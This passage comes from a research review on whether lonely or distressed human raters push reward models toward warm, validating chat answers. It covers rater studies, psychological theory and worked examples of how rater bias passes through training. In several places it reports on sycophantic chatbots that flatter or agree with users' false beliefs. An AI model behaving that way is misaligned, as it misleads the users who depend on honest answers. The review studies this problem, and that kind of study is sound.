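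A demographic label can also be a proxy for another factor. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied Community Alignment, another dataset of preferences between chat answers. Reward models were worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education unless those choices were in the training data. Almost all of these people were recruited in a second round aimed at less educated users, so the difference might come from how they were recruited rather than from their education.

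### What happens when researchers measure psychology

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured psychological traits directly. They recruited 100 people on Prolific. Each participant scored the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible) and completed questionnaires on personal values, moral judgment, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. The researchers condensed 21 psychological measures into three broad factors and combined these with ten other characteristics, including age, income, politics and experience of online abuse.

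Together, these characteristics explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of characteristics, such as education with a caring, open-minded outlook. The content of the requests explained 27.3%. Li, Mire and colleagues note that their design limits how much variance personal traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between requests. But even of the variance that request content leaves unexplained, the characteristics account for only about 3%, or about 9% with combinations included.

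These results do not rule out an effect of loneliness. The participants rated requests for harm and did not choose between a comforting answer and a critical one. The broad factors may also have hidden the effects of narrower traits, since one factor combines empathy with imagination and knowledge of AI. In the earlier toxicity studies, the clearest results came from beliefs closely related to the posts, such as racist beliefs among people rating anti-Black language. If loneliness works similarly, it should affect ratings most when users describe a personal conflict or ask for comfort, and hardly at all when they want help with a spreadsheet.

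Demographics are weak proxies for psychological traits such as loneliness. Adjusting for demographic differences left most of the gap in depression between MTurk workers and the public unexplained. Similarly, balancing a rater pool by age, gender and education would not necessarily balance it for loneliness. For the same reason, finding no difference between the choices of men and women, or of young and old raters, is not good evidence that lonely and non-lonely raters choose alike.

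### How often raters contradict themselves

The same person sometimes gives very different scores to identical or equivalent text. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant scored an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, they compared scores that the same person gave to two requests with the same meaning but different wording. The scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of 281 such comparisons.

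They also report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Their detailed results suggest a smaller shift in ratings, because the 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

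Ghafouri and colleagues determined the verdict on each of 150 requests by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of the requests, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. Removing the less consistent raters changed only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%.

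The consistency measure is also questionable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. But requests on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater who tells them apart may count as less consistent than one who marks the whole theme as harmful. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores.

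Neither demographics nor the three psychological factors predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer could not use questionnaires like these to screen them out. Even so, filtering by consistency can make a pool's labels more reliable and also shift its average opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether it would also change a pool's preference for warm answers.

A small repeat test gives a rough limit on how much of the variation in labels any lasting trait could explain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer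 much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

Suppose a person chooses the first answer with probability p each time, independently of the earlier choice. Then

probability of the same choice twice = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8 (or 0.2). Someone who knew every lasting fact about the rater and the two answers could therefore predict the choice correctly at most 80% of the time. If people choose each side about equally often, lasting influences account for 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 36% of the variance in choices. Some of that 36% comes from real differences in quality between the answers, so the raters' traits can explain only part of it.

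With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, which would put the limit between 14% and 58%. Also, the participants were judging the use of personal information, and people might be more or less consistent when judging warmth.

A trait can explain very little of the variance in individual choices and still shift the rater pool's average. Suppose a third of raters are lonely and choose the validating answer 56% of the time, while the others choose it 50% of the time. Loneliness would explain only about 0.3% of the variance, which a study with 100 raters could easily miss. Yet the pool would choose the validating answer 52% of the time, compared with 51% if one rater in six were lonely. Collecting thousands of labels would not remove this shift, because many raters share the preference, whereas random reversals tend to cancel out.

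### Which datasets record more than demographics

Public datasets mostly record facts that are easy to ask raters about. The table lists the datasets used in the studies above that include information about individual raters or groups of raters.

| Dataset | What raters judged | What it records about them |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | Texts such as emails and Reddit comments | Gender, race, age, occupation, education |
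| PRISM | Chat-model answers | Demographics, including marital status; familiarity with AI and attitudes towards it |
| Community Alignment | Chat-model answers | 28 items of information, including education |
| MultiPref | Pairs of AI answers | Whether the rater was an expert |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas | Pairs of actions | Nationality, age, gender |
| PluriHarms | Requests to an AI | Demographics, values, moral judgment, empathy, imagination, knowledge of AI |

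PluriHarms includes standard psychological questionnaires, but its raters did not choose between answers. PRISM's raters did, and Verhoeven and colleagues count 77 items of information about each participant. Marital status is the demographic attribute in PRISM closest to loneliness, since MTurk workers without a partner were lonelier at every age. Li, Fang and colleagues found that seven of the nine reward models agreed significantly more with some marital-status groups in PRISM than with others, by between 2 and 7 percentage points. But marital status also varies with age and religion, and many people without a partner are not lonely, so these gaps cannot show whether lonely raters prefer warmer answers.

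## Does loneliness or strain change which answers people choose?

People who feel isolated tend to use chatbots for company more than others do, but no known study has tested whether lonely people are more likely to choose the warmer or more validating of two answers. Psychological theories give reasons to expect either a stronger or a weaker preference for such answers. There is also no direct evidence that temporary distress makes raters prefer validation.

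### What psychological theories predict

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people are more likely to see human qualities in nonhuman things when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to predict what the thing will do, and when they lack social connection (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, *The User-In-Context Framework*, 2026). A lonely rater might therefore sense a person behind a chat answer and respond to its sympathy as if a friend had offered it, which would raise the rater's warmth weight. The theory explains only why the rater might sense a person, and someone can see a mind in a chatbot without preferring its kindest answers.

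Cacioppo's work with Louise Hawkley suggests the opposite. In their account, loneliness makes people watch for signs of rejection and expect others to treat them badly. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that chronically lonely people may therefore be less inclined to see a chatbot as humanlike. In the quarrel example, a wary rater might dismiss praise for the man's patience as flattery.

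But people who are wary of other people may not be wary of machines. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a person, while those who chose a person expected no difference. The comparison did not involve loneliness, but it suggests how fear of judgment could draw a lonely person towards a chatbot. The same fear could make them dislike an answer that criticises the angry message. Wariness might therefore make a rater like warmth less and validation more.

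The idea closest to the everyday version of the hypothesis is the comparison level, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced in 1959. It is the standard of treatment a person has come to expect from relationships, and anything above it feels satisfying. A rater who is used to little kindness should therefore find an ordinarily kind answer generous. However, this does not mean that the rater will choose the kinder of two answers more often. Let w(A) and w(B) be the warmth of the two answers and c the rater's comparison level. If the rater values each answer by how far its warmth exceeds c, the difference in value is

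[w(A) − c] − [w(B) − c] = w(A) − w(B)

A rater with a low comparison level, meaning one who is used to less warmth, sees both answers as better by the same amount, so the choice between them doesn't change. But if extra warmth also counts for less once an answer is far above what a person is used to, this rater would care less than others about a difference in warmth between the two answers.

This version of the hypothesis fits thumbs ratings better than paired choices, because users judge one answer at a time, with no second answer to cancel the effect. Someone who rarely hears kind words might give a kind answer a thumbs-up, while someone who hears them daily might not rate it.

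Comparison levels may also change as people use AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had Americans discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one, although they spent no less time with other people. Much of this gap was statistically associated with feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by friends and family. This correlation is consistent with the chatbot raising their standard for being understood. A lonely person's low comparison level may therefore soon rise if they talk to a flattering chatbot every day.

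Social baseline theory implies, at most, that a rater without reliable company will find a long session of comparisons more tiring, and it makes no direct prediction about ratings. A tired rater might rely on shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer, but the theory gives no reason to think these shortcuts favour warmth.

### Using AI for company

Research on loneliness and chatbots covers three easily confused outcomes: using AI for company, becoming attached to it, and choosing the warmer of two answers. Most of the evidence concerns use and attachment, but only choices between answers are directly relevant to preference labels, since someone can talk to a chatbot every evening and still prefer blunt advice.

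Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month survey by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn of 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. At any one time, 26% to 30% of them used chatbots for social purposes, including companionship and advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one point tended to report more of this use four months later, and people also tended to feel more isolated after their use increased. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and the data cannot establish cause.

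Social isolation seems to affect why people use companion apps more than how intensively they use them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented personalities. Users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the app, and they disclosed more about themselves, but they did not use it more intensively.

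Having a smaller social network was only weakly linked to companionship use. Companionship was the main reason for 11.8% of users, and users whose network was one standard deviation smaller were about three percentage points more likely to name it. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation. In the chat histories that 237 users donated, network size did not predict the share of conversations involving companionship. People's stated reasons also don't reliably show what they do, since almost half of the donors who had not named companionship as their main use had at least one such conversation.

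Lonely people may also talk to chatbots differently. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) analyses conversations from the month-long trial that Fang and colleagues also describe. Automated classifiers detected more emotional cues in the conversations of participants who were lonelier at the start. If this holds among ordinary users, lonely users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will more often concern emotional conversations, where warmth matters most. Lonely users could then have an outsized effect on how a model responds to distress, even if they prefer the same answers as everyone else.

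People who want an AI's company may also rate the same warmth more highly. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues let participants choose between an AI and a stranger, then ignored the choice and randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Participants rated the AI's support above human support only if they had chosen the AI. Those who had chosen a person but got the AI rated its empathy no higher than other participants rated the strangers'. An automated judge rated the AI's replies equally empathic whether or not participants had chosen it, so the difference seems to come from the participants, not the replies.

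Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants' conversation partners but not their preferences, so people who chose the AI may differ from the rest in many ways, and loneliness is only one possibility. The experiments also compared an AI with a person, whereas a rater compares two answers from an AI. The result still identifies a possible source of bias in thumbs ratings, because people who seek out a chatbot for support may reward its sympathy more than people who end up in an emotional conversation by accident.

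### Becoming attached to a chatbot

Attachment theory describes how people look to particular others for safety and comfort. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that relationships with companion apps show all four usual signs of attachment. Users try to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and gain confidence from it to do other things. De Freitas considers the evidence for the last sign the weakest.

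People's bonds with AI seem to depend heavily on the product. De Freitas describes research in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users placed ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Findings about companion apps may therefore apply poorly to people who rate answers from a general assistant.

Seeing a chatbot as humanlike may be one step towards attachment. Guingrich and Graziano tested whether loneliness encourages this in a trial that randomly assigned 183 Prolific members to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had used Replika. Among those 78, loneliness on the first day was almost unrelated to how humanlike they later found the chatbot (rho = 0.03 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.83). With so few people, the true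 correlation could plausibly be between about −0.2 and 0.25, so the result is evidence against a strong link but doesn't rule out a weak one.

The desire to connect with others was a much better predictor (rho = 0.40). Guingrich and Graziano measured it with three statements about the present moment, such as "I want or need company right now." The loneliness scale instead measures how often a person has certain feelings, and someone who often feels lonely may still want to be left alone at a given moment. The desire to connect did not predict how humanlike the other participants found their word games, so the link is unlikely to come from people who give high answers to every question.

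The desire for company also changed over a few weeks. Replika users wanted company more than word-game players did on days 7 and 14, but not on days 1 or 21. The desire was therefore more like a temporary state than a stable trait. If it also affects which answers people choose, a loneliness questionnaire at recruitment could miss it.

Other researchers have found the link with loneliness that this trial did not. Guingrich and Graziano cite earlier studies in which lonelier people saw gadgets and robots as more humanlike, and an experiment in which people attributed more mind to nonhuman agents after researchers told them they were likely to end up alone. Fabes and colleagues cite Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2025), who found that loneliness correlated with seeing chatbots as humanlike, feeling connected to them and trusting them.

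These results can be reconciled. Being told to expect a lonely future probably creates a sudden need for company, which is more like the momentary desire in the Replika trial than like years of loneliness. The trial's wide margin of error also does not rule out a modest correlation among people in general.

Another possibility is that loneliness has opposite effects on different people. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions about loneliness, attachment style and intimacy with the AI. Lonelier users reported less intimacy if they were securely attached (comfortable with closeness), but more if they were avoidant (usually keeping their distance from others) or ambivalent (alternating between seeking closeness and withdrawing). Results were mixed for anxious users, who seek closeness excessively. A study that ignored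 attachment style could average these opposite patterns and find almost no effect of loneliness.

The result for avoidant users complicates the suggestion that people with an insecure attachment style will distrust a comforting answer. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that avoidant people may accept closeness from an AI because they can control it. However, they surveyed people only once and included only those who already used AI companions. The survey would miss lonely people who had tried a companion and disliked it, which could distort the pattern if most of them shared one attachment style.

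### Choosing the warmer of two answers

Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They asked 500 Prolific members to discuss a personal situation briefly with three versions of GPT-4o and then choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. One version agreed with the user, another stayed neutral, and the third questioned the user's views. All three had the same instructions on tone, so the experiment mainly tested a preference for validation rather than for warmth. Most participants (54.6%) chose the agreeable version. Ibrahim and colleagues report no analysis of whether lonelier participants chose it more often.

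The three-week study did examine social ties. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for personal advice and their inclination to ask friends and family. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. If validation is especially rewarding to isolated people, the gap should have narrowed more for participants with weak social networks, but the study found no statistically detectable difference.

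This is modest evidence against the hypothesis. The study measured the strength of people's social networks, which is closer to social isolation than to loneliness, and most lonely people in the Canadian survey were not isolated. The overall effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the study had little chance of detecting a moderate difference between well-connected and poorly connected participants. The study also measured people's inclination to consult an AI, not their choice between two answers.

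*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that measured loneliness directly. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five versions of a language model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly, which they created by adjusting the model's internal activity. Participants first completed the eight-item UCLA loneliness scale and the Lubben scale. They then talked to their version every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

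On average, participants found the friendlier versions more likeable and engaging but no more helpful, and they preferred moderate friendliness to the most intense level. Kirk and colleagues used the loneliness scores to test whether a month of conversations changed people's social health, and the model's friendliness made no clear difference. They do not report in their main results whether participants who started out lonelier liked the friendlier versions more. The trial collected the data needed to check this, so a new analysis might answer the question without new participants.

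Even that analysis would leave two gaps. Each participant in the trial used only one version, so the ratings are closer to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings than to paired choices. The friendlier versions were also more sycophantic. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. If lonely participants did prefer the friendlier versions, the reason could be their tone or their tendency to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping the instructions on tone the same, but they did not compare lonely participants' choices with those of other participants.

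The second link in the hypothesis therefore remains an assumption. Evidence on companionship makes it more plausible that lonely users will rate answers in emotional conversations, but it does not show which answers they will prefer.

### Distress during the work

Raters who are not lonely might also favour validating answers when under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged psychological strain makes raters prefer answers that acknowledge emotion immediately, validate without conditions, mirror the user's feelings and delay practical advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity". In the quarrel example, a strained rater would favour an answer that dwells on how much the silence hurts over one that soon suggests an apology.

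Raters' strain might come from other work, such as labelling violent material for the same contractor. If so, their choices should change after those assignments, even when the next batch of comparisons is harmless. The comparisons themselves might also be upsetting, if raters must read many messages about abuse, self-harm or grief. In that case, their choices should change during a session as upsetting messages accumulate.

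Part of the argument rests on feelings-as-information theory, which holds that people use their current mood as evidence about whatever they are judging. The theory alone does not predict a preference for validation, because a low mood may make a rater judge both answers to the quarrel more harshly without changing which one they choose, just as a comparison level cancels out. To change the choice, the mood must affect how the rater judges one answer more than the other. That could happen if the validating answer briefly comforts the rater, who then takes the comfort as a sign of quality. Research on the theory also suggests that people discount a feeling once they recognise an unrelated cause, so a rater who knows that the previous task was upsetting may correct for it.

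Attachment theory holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that distressed raters will therefore reward answers that offer both. But a paid rater usually reads comfort addressed to someone else, so the argument depends on the rater responding as if it were personal. That seems more likely when the message describes a problem the rater knows. The difficulty doesn't arise with thumbs ratings, because users are rating answers to their own messages.

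Avoidant people tend to withdraw under stress rather than seek closeness, and exhausted raters might lose patience with long emotional answers and prefer short practical ones. So the same working conditions could push some raters towards validating answers and others away from them.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
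2. Models trained on their choices show the style most strongly in reply to messages about trauma, loneliness or attachment, and least in reply to factual questions.
3. Models trained with different rater populations and working conditions differ most on messages related to trauma and least on neutral ones.
4. When users are distressed, affected models give more validation relative to practical suggestions than models trained under standard conditions do.
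5. When a message hints at suicidal thoughts or is otherwise on the borderline of what a model should answer, affected models tend to offer support instead of a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and outsiders cannot test it because AI companies hold the records. The other four describe how finished models behave, which could have other explanations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast their second prediction with a model that is equally warm on every subject, but few developers would aim for that. A developer who told calm raters to be gentle with grieving users would also get a model that is warmest when users are distressed. This prediction also concerns the loneliness of the user who writes the message, so we would learn nothing about lonely raters by confirming it.

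Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a reason to doubt that preferences would move in only one direction. In the first conversation, participants found the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Raters who read warm answers all day might tire of them in the same way, which would work against the first prediction. The comparison is imperfect because these participants held short conversations of their own rather than spending long shifts reading distressing material.

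Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that preference raters changed in this way, or that such a change affected any particular model. The working conditions they cite come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling rather than preference rating.

### How a trait and a state differ in the data

Loneliness that lasts for years and distress that lasts for a week could both make a rater choose more validating answers, but they would leave different patterns in the labels. One way to describe this is to split a rater's warmth weight at a given time into three parts:

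warmth weight of rater i at time t = m + u(i) + v(i, t)

Here m is the average for the pool, u(i) is the rater's lasting difference from that average, and v(i, t) is a temporary departure from the rater's usual level. Long-term loneliness would affect u, while a distressing assignment would affect v. The same approach works for validation.

The invented figures below show how often three raters chose the more validating answer over four weeks. In week 3, Emil and Farah also labelled descriptions of violence, while Dana did not.

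| Rater | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 60% | 61% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Emil | 50% | 50% | 65% | 51% | 54% |
| Farah | 50% | 49% | 64% | 49% | 53% |

Dana's figures suggest a trait, because she leans towards validation from the start and hardly changes. Emil's and Farah's show a temporary state, because both depart from their usual level in the same week and then return to it. From the averages alone, all three would appear to have a steady preference for validation.

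Real data also vary by chance. If a rater labels 400 pairs in a week and chooses the validating answer about half the time, chance can move the weekly figure by about five percentage points either way. Emil's jump would still stand out, but a three-point change would not. If 100 raters all shifted by three points in the same week, the change would be clear, because chance would move the figure for their combined 40,000 labels by only about half a point.

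A shared change could have other explanations. The messages in week 3 might have been sadder, so that more comforting answers really were better. The company might have changed its instructions or switched to a new version of the chat model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore say that their hypothesis would gain support only if the change remained after researchers accounted for the topic, the model version and the instructions. Following the same raters over time would also help, because if raters who dislike emotional answers resign, the pool's average will move towards validation even if nobody has changed their mind.

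If each label has a date, a sudden shift shared by many raters may be detectable without rater identifiers, but detecting a lasting difference between people would require them. Identifiers would show that Dana consistently prefers validation, but linking that preference to loneliness would require a separate measure of loneliness.

Some cases will not fit neatly into either category. If a rater is under strain throughout their contract, there is no calm period for comparison, so the strain will look like a trait. If a rater is lonely only because they have just moved to a new city, a single questionnaire at recruitment would label them lonely for the whole project, even after they had made friends.

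## How differences among raters enter the reward model

If lonely raters judge warmth differently from other raters, the difference affects the reward model only by changing which answers win comparisons. A simple model of how raters score answers shows which differences matter and how large their effect could be.

### What comparing two answers removes

Suppose that rater i's score for answer A has three parts:

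score(i, A) = q(A) + b(i) × w(A) + c(i)

Here q(A) is the answer's quality, w(A) is its warmth, and b(i) is how much weight rater i gives to warmth. The constant c(i) is high for a rater who likes almost every answer and low for one who is hard to please. In this model, raters agree about quality and differ only in how much they value warmth and how generous they are overall.

A rater who compares two answers chooses according to the difference between their scores:

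score(i, A) − score(i, B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + b(i) × [w(A) − w(B)]

The constant cancels, just as a rater's comparison level does.

Exam boards rely on the same fact. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, explain that an examiner's leniency or severity affects the marks they give to single pieces of work, but cancels out when they decide which of two pieces is better. They add the condition that judges must be able to see differences in quality using shared criteria. A rater with an unusual warmth weight does not meet this condition, because warmth counts for more or less in that rater's idea of a good answer than in other raters'.

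*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a message does not change the chat model that training would ideally produce. The amount can differ between messages. A rater who scores answers to sad messages more generously therefore does not change that model, provided that both answers being compared gain equally.

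A low social baseline may make every answer seem kinder to a rater. This raises c(i), the rater's constant offset, which cancels out when the rater compares two answers. The baseline biases pairwise labels only if it also changes how much weight the rater gives to warmth, and no known study has shown that it does.

The estimated weights also depend on how consistently a rater chooses. The Bradley-Terry formula measures score differences relative to the randomness in people's choices, so a more erratic rater gets smaller estimated weights for both quality and warmth. If lonely raters were more tired or distracted than others, their estimated warmth weight would be lower even if their tastes were the same.

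### Ratings of one answer at a time

When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, there is no second score to subtract:

P(thumbs-up from rater i) = sigmoid(q(A) + b(i) × w(A) + c(i))

A rater's constant still affects how often they approve of an answer. If an answer's quality and warmth add up to zero, a rater with a constant of 0 approves of it 50% of the time, and a rater with a constant of 1 approves of it 73% of the time.

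Generous rating alone need not make a model warmer. If generous raters supply the same share of the ratings for warm and plain answers, both kinds gain about equally. Warm answers gain more if generous raters supply a larger share of their ratings. In an invented example, nobody cares about warmth, but lonely users have a constant of 1 and everyone else has a constant of 0. If lonely users supply half the ratings of warm answers and a fifth of the ratings of plain ones, the warm answers get a thumbs-up 62% of the time and the plain ones 55%. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to favour warmth even though no user preferred it.

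Something like this could happen if lonely users write more emotional messages and the chat model answers such messages more warmly. The reward model also receives the message as input, which helps it separate the effect of the message from the effect of the answer, but it cannot do this fully if the message contains little information about who wrote it.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, 2025) collected ratings of single answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Black participants rated the answers 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings,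 so they are not differences in average score. The regression included a constant for each participant because some people give higher ratings than others.

The reported group differences could have two causes. One group may rate every answer higher, or it may give higher ratings to answers with particular features. Only the second would affect which of two answers the group prefers.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate chat models on each group's ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings produced more emotionally aware answers than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and the same was true of liberals' ratings compared with conservatives'. The gap was about five percentage points in each case. Black participants and conservatives had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, but their ratings produced less emotionally aware models. Perhaps they also rated mediocre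 answers highly, so training did less to improve on such answers.

If a low social baseline had the same effect, lonely raters who scored answers one at a time for warmth would make a model less warm, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The comparison is loose because Ali and colleagues did not measure loneliness, and they asked participants how emotionally aware an answer was rather than how much they liked it.

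### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two answers are equal in quality, but one is warmer by one unit. Ordinary raters give warmth a weight of 0.4 and choose the warmer answer 59.9% of the time. Lonely raters give warmth a weight of 1.0 and choose the warmer answer 73.1% of the time. Lonely people make up 30% of the rater pool but 20% of the target population.

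Rater pool: 0.7 × 0.599 + 0.3 × 0.731 = 0.638

Target population: 0.8 × 0.599 + 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.625

If the warm answer wins with probability p, the reward model scores it log(p / (1 − p)) higher than the other answer. This difference is 0.568 for the pool and 0.512 for the target population.

Training then increases the advantage's effect. For the ideal result of training, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the formula

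factor by which the warm answer's odds rise = exp(reward advantage / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A smaller penalty allows a larger change. The table uses a penalty of 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time.

| Stage | Target population (20% lonely) | Rater pool (30% lonely) | Effect of the extra lonely raters |
|---|---|---|---|
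| Comparisons the warm answer wins | 62.5% | 63.8% | 1.3 points more |
| Reward advantage | 0.512 | 0.568 | 0.057 more |
| Factor by which its odds rise | about 166 | about 294 | about 1.8 times as large |
| How often the trained model gives it | 99.4% | 99.7% | 0.3 points more |

Overrepresenting lonely raters multiplies the odds of the warm answer by about 1.8, while the target population's own preferences multiply them by about 166. A model trained on a representative pool would therefore also almost always give the warm answer, so the extra lonely raters would hardly change what users see.

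Differences among raters matter more when warmth and quality conflict. Suppose the plain answer is better by about 0.52 units of quality, so that the target population splits evenly between it and the warm answer. The rater pool would choose the warm answer 51.5% of the time, and training would make the model give it 64% of the time instead of 50%. In the quarrel example, the warm answer would be comforting but contain somewhat worse advice.

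The effect also has an upper limit. If the answers were again equal in quality and lonely raters always chose the warm one, it would win 71.9% of comparisons in the pool and 67.9% in the target population. The odds would be nearly seven times too high, and a stronger taste for warmth could not raise them further. The effect could grow only if lonely raters were more heavily over-represented.

The results depend heavily on the penalty. With a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1, the extra lonely raters would raise the odds by only 6%. The formula also describes an ideal fit, whereas Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a real reward model learns from many pairs at once and may not exactly match the preferences for any one pair. A small shift is more likely to affect the reward model if it recurs across a class of messages, such as those about personal conflicts.

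### Majority voting

Some developers show each pair to several raters and keep only the majority's choice. If each of three randomly chosen raters picks the warm answer with probability p, the probability that it wins the vote is

P(at least two of three) = 3p² − 2p³

In the example, this raises the warm answer's share from 63.8% to 70.2% in the pool and from 62.5% to 68.4% in the target population. Its reward advantage becomes 0.858 in the pool and 0.771 in the target population. The excess caused by the unrepresentative pool therefore grows from about 0.057 to 0.087. With the same drift penalty, the odds become about 2.4 times too high instead of 1.8 times.

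Voting has this effect because it discards the minority's choices. When two of three raters choose the warm answer, the data look the same as when all three do. For any pair of answers, a vote of three multiplies a small shift in the reward difference by 1.5 to 2, and larger panels multiply it by more. With five raters, the excess in the example would be 0.111. Keeping all three labels as separate comparisons would leave the excess at 0.057.

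Voting also exaggerates preferences that the developer wants to learn. Even with representative raters, a vote of three would multiply the warm answer's odds by about 2,200, compared with 166 without voting, so a developer would be wrong to attribute the whole increase in warmth to lonely raters.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters when training models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and using only the first rater's judgment by 0.146. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, but raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so this method left little training data.

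The experiment suggests that majority voting throws away useful information. Keeping every rating worked better than voting, and the larger amount of data probably does not explain why. It provides about three times as many training examples, but averaging leaves only one per answer, as voting does, and worked almost as well as keeping them all. The experiment did not test whether voting exaggerates a preference for warmth, since the raters judged the toxicity of single answers.

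### Raters who work in groups

Raters often work for the same contractor, with the same instructions and schedule, and their labels may resemble one another's. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard statistical formula, the design effect, to show what this does to the data:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ measures how much more alike two raters in the same group are than two from different groups. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they always give the same label. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

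With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so one label from each of 1,000 raters is only as informative as about 48 independent labels. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured ρ for preference raters.

Clustering reduces precision but does not change the mean shift. In the worked example, lonely raters make up an extra 10% of the pool, and each is 13.2 percentage points more likely than an ordinary rater to choose the warm answer. Multiplying these two figures gives the mean shift of 1.3 percentage points, which does not depend on ρ.

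However, a developer usually collects a dataset only once, so precision still matters. For the pair in the example, the average of 1,000 independent labels would typically be 1.5 points from the true average. With a design effect of 20.9, the average of the same number of labels would typically be about 7 points off, in either direction. Clustering could therefore lead one dataset to show a strong preference for warmth and another hardly any, even if the contractors' raters were no lonelier than the public on average.

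The formula also applies to many labels from one person. In the example, the difference between lonely and ordinary raters gives two labels from the same rater a correlation of about 0.016. If a team of 40 raters, like the one behind InstructGPT, each labelled 1,000 such pairs, their 40,000 labels would be as informative as about 2,400 independent ones. Chance in recruiting the 40 people would typically shift the warm answer's share by about one percentage point, almost as much as the 1.3 points from the assumed over-representation. Collecting more labels from the same people would barely reduce this chance variation.

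### When training amplifies a preference

The worked example had only two possible answers. A real chat model can write a huge number of answers to any message, and some of the warm ones will score badly. Shapira and colleagues work out when optimising a reward makes a behaviour more common across all possible answers. Their main case is agreement with a user's false belief.

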